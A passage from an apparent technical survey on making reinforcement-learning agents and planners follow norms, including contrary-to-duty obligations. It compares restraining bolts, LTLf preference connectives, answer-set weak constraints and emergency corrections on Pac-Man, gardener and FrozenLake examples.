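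However, the repair required little sacrifice. Pac-Man loses one point per turn, plus any risk from waiting. The search covered only penalties between 50 and 5,000, so r₂ in the earlier calculation was at least 50 times the direct loss from the repair. The merchant faces a harder test because it has to give up its goods. The experiment shows that deep learning agents can learn a contrary-to-duty obligation, but not how well they learn one that requires a substantial sacrifice.

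Agents that learned from images of the game also did less well. They learned to obey the vegan and hungry norms separately, but they did not learn good policies for the sets that combined them, including the one with the contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between passing up a ghost and receiving the penalty for missing the deadline.

The search for penalties also takes a lot of computation. It tries 100 combinations for each set of norms and trains five agents with each combination. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search at that length needs about 2,500 core-hours. When Neufeld and colleagues applied the search to the merchant, it found different penalties from those the 2025 algorithm found, which looks for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same behaviour.

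### Preferences over temporal goals

A designer can also rank traces without choosing a penalty for each norm. Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, add two connectives to LTLf, ordered disjunction and prioritised conjunction. Ordered disjunction means "the first if possible, otherwise the second". Prioritised conjunction requires both formulas but gives the first more weight. Negation can appear only inside the ordinary LTLf formulas.

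With ELSE for ordered disjunction, the merchant's norms become

G ¬d ELSE G(d → u).

This looks like the reparation chain ¬d ⊗ u, but each option describes a whole trace. A trace that satisfies the first option has degree 1, and one that satisfies only the second has degree 2. The dissatisfaction score is the degree divided by one more than the number of options. A trace that satisfies neither option scores 1, the worst possible score.

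A designer can add a middle option that allows danger once, provided the merchant unloads: G(d → u) ∧ G(d → ¬X F d). The scores are then as follows.

| Trace | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Repaired | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Repeated | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Unrepaired | 1 | 1 |

Three options are enough to distinguish all four traces. But the number of ranks is fixed in advance, so if a merchant has entered danger twice, entering a third time does not worsen its score as long as it unloads again. After one failure to unload, the score stays at 1 whatever the merchant does.

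Li and colleagues translate such a formula into a weighted automaton and prove that the best policy for the combined process minimises the expected score. The spacing between the scores therefore matters. With two options, a policy that always leads to the repaired trace has an expected score of 2/3, and so does a policy with equal chances of the clean and unrepaired traces. The planner ranks the two policies equally, which someone who only wanted to rank the traces may not have intended.

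The experiments used a robot on an 8-by-8 grid where moves sometimes go wrong. The robot had to visit region b or, failing that, region a or c. From most starting cells, it was more likely to reach b, and less likely to reach a or c, than a robot given the same goals joined by an ordinary "or". Planning took at most 0.1 seconds but requires a model of the environment. The experiments didn't include norms.

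When an agent can't satisfy all its constraints together, minimum-violation planning chooses which of the less important ones to break. If a planner only records which constraints fail, the repaired and repeated traces tie, because both break only G ¬d. To separate them, the planner has to count the steps at which the merchant is in danger, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's method does.

Most planners of this kind assume that the designer can compare any two outcomes. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022) instead lets some outcomes remain unranked. This suits the merchant's original norms, which leave the unrepaired and repeated traces unranked.

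### Priority levels in answer-set programs

Answer-set programs can express a strict ranking directly through weak constraints, which are conditions that a solution may break for a penalty. Each weak constraint can have a priority level, and the solver minimises the penalty at the highest level before it considers the next. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP* (2023) develops a way to write norms as weak constraints by working through puzzles such as the fence scenario, then uses it to filter Pac-Man's actions.

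*ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) uses weak constraints to correct an agent that has already learned its task. At each step, a solver plans a fixed number of actions ahead and the agent takes the first. A "strict" correction minimises the total penalty for violations in the worst case, then stays as close as possible to the agent's learned preferences. A "utility-based" correction maximises expected reward minus the penalty for violations, so enough reward can again outweigh a violation.

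Their example is a gardener that crosses a board and kills any plant or frog in a cell it enters. The plants stay still, but the frogs move unpredictably. The program gives the highest priority to avoiding steps at which the gardener might kill a frog, the next to sparing plants and the lowest to following the learned preferences. A strict correction that looks two steps ahead protects the frogs, but the gardener may never reach its target, much like the car that stays in the garage.

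The merchant's norms would fit this format, with one weak constraint for each step in danger and another for each step in danger without unloading. The solver would choose to unload after a violation and would count repeated violations. But it would need a model of the forest and would miss a dangerous area beyond its planning horizon. Adam and Eiter consider only norms that apply at every step, so their method doesn't cover a fine due by the end of the month.

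Neufeld and colleagues (2026) compare restraining bolts against both these corrections and OFTEN-DEEPRL, a later method that builds the corrections into deep learning. The "vegetarian" norms in the table allow Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones.

| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: games won | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and Eiter's corrections | 0.19 | 88% | 0.05 | 74% |
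| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 0.03 | 88% |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 0.024 | 88% |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 0.053 | 90% |

The bolts did clearly better on the vegan norm, but the results for the vegetarian norms were close. Training with the bolts took more games, but each training step was faster because it involved no planning. The comparison didn't include a contrary-to-duty obligation.

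Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, tested contrary-to-duty obligations with an answer-set planner and Q-learning. The agent crosses a frozen lake that it shares with a second, moving figure. It must not be on the same tile as this figure, and if it is, it must move straight ahead. Because the ice is slippery, the agent can break the first rule even when it follows its plan. The agents learned fixed norms, but Schmitt reports that changing norms and contrary-to-duty obligations remained a significant challenge. Planning sped up learning but worked less well when the planner's model was incomplete. Penalties improved compliance but risked slowing learning or producing poorer policies. Schmitt suggests combining planning with penalties.
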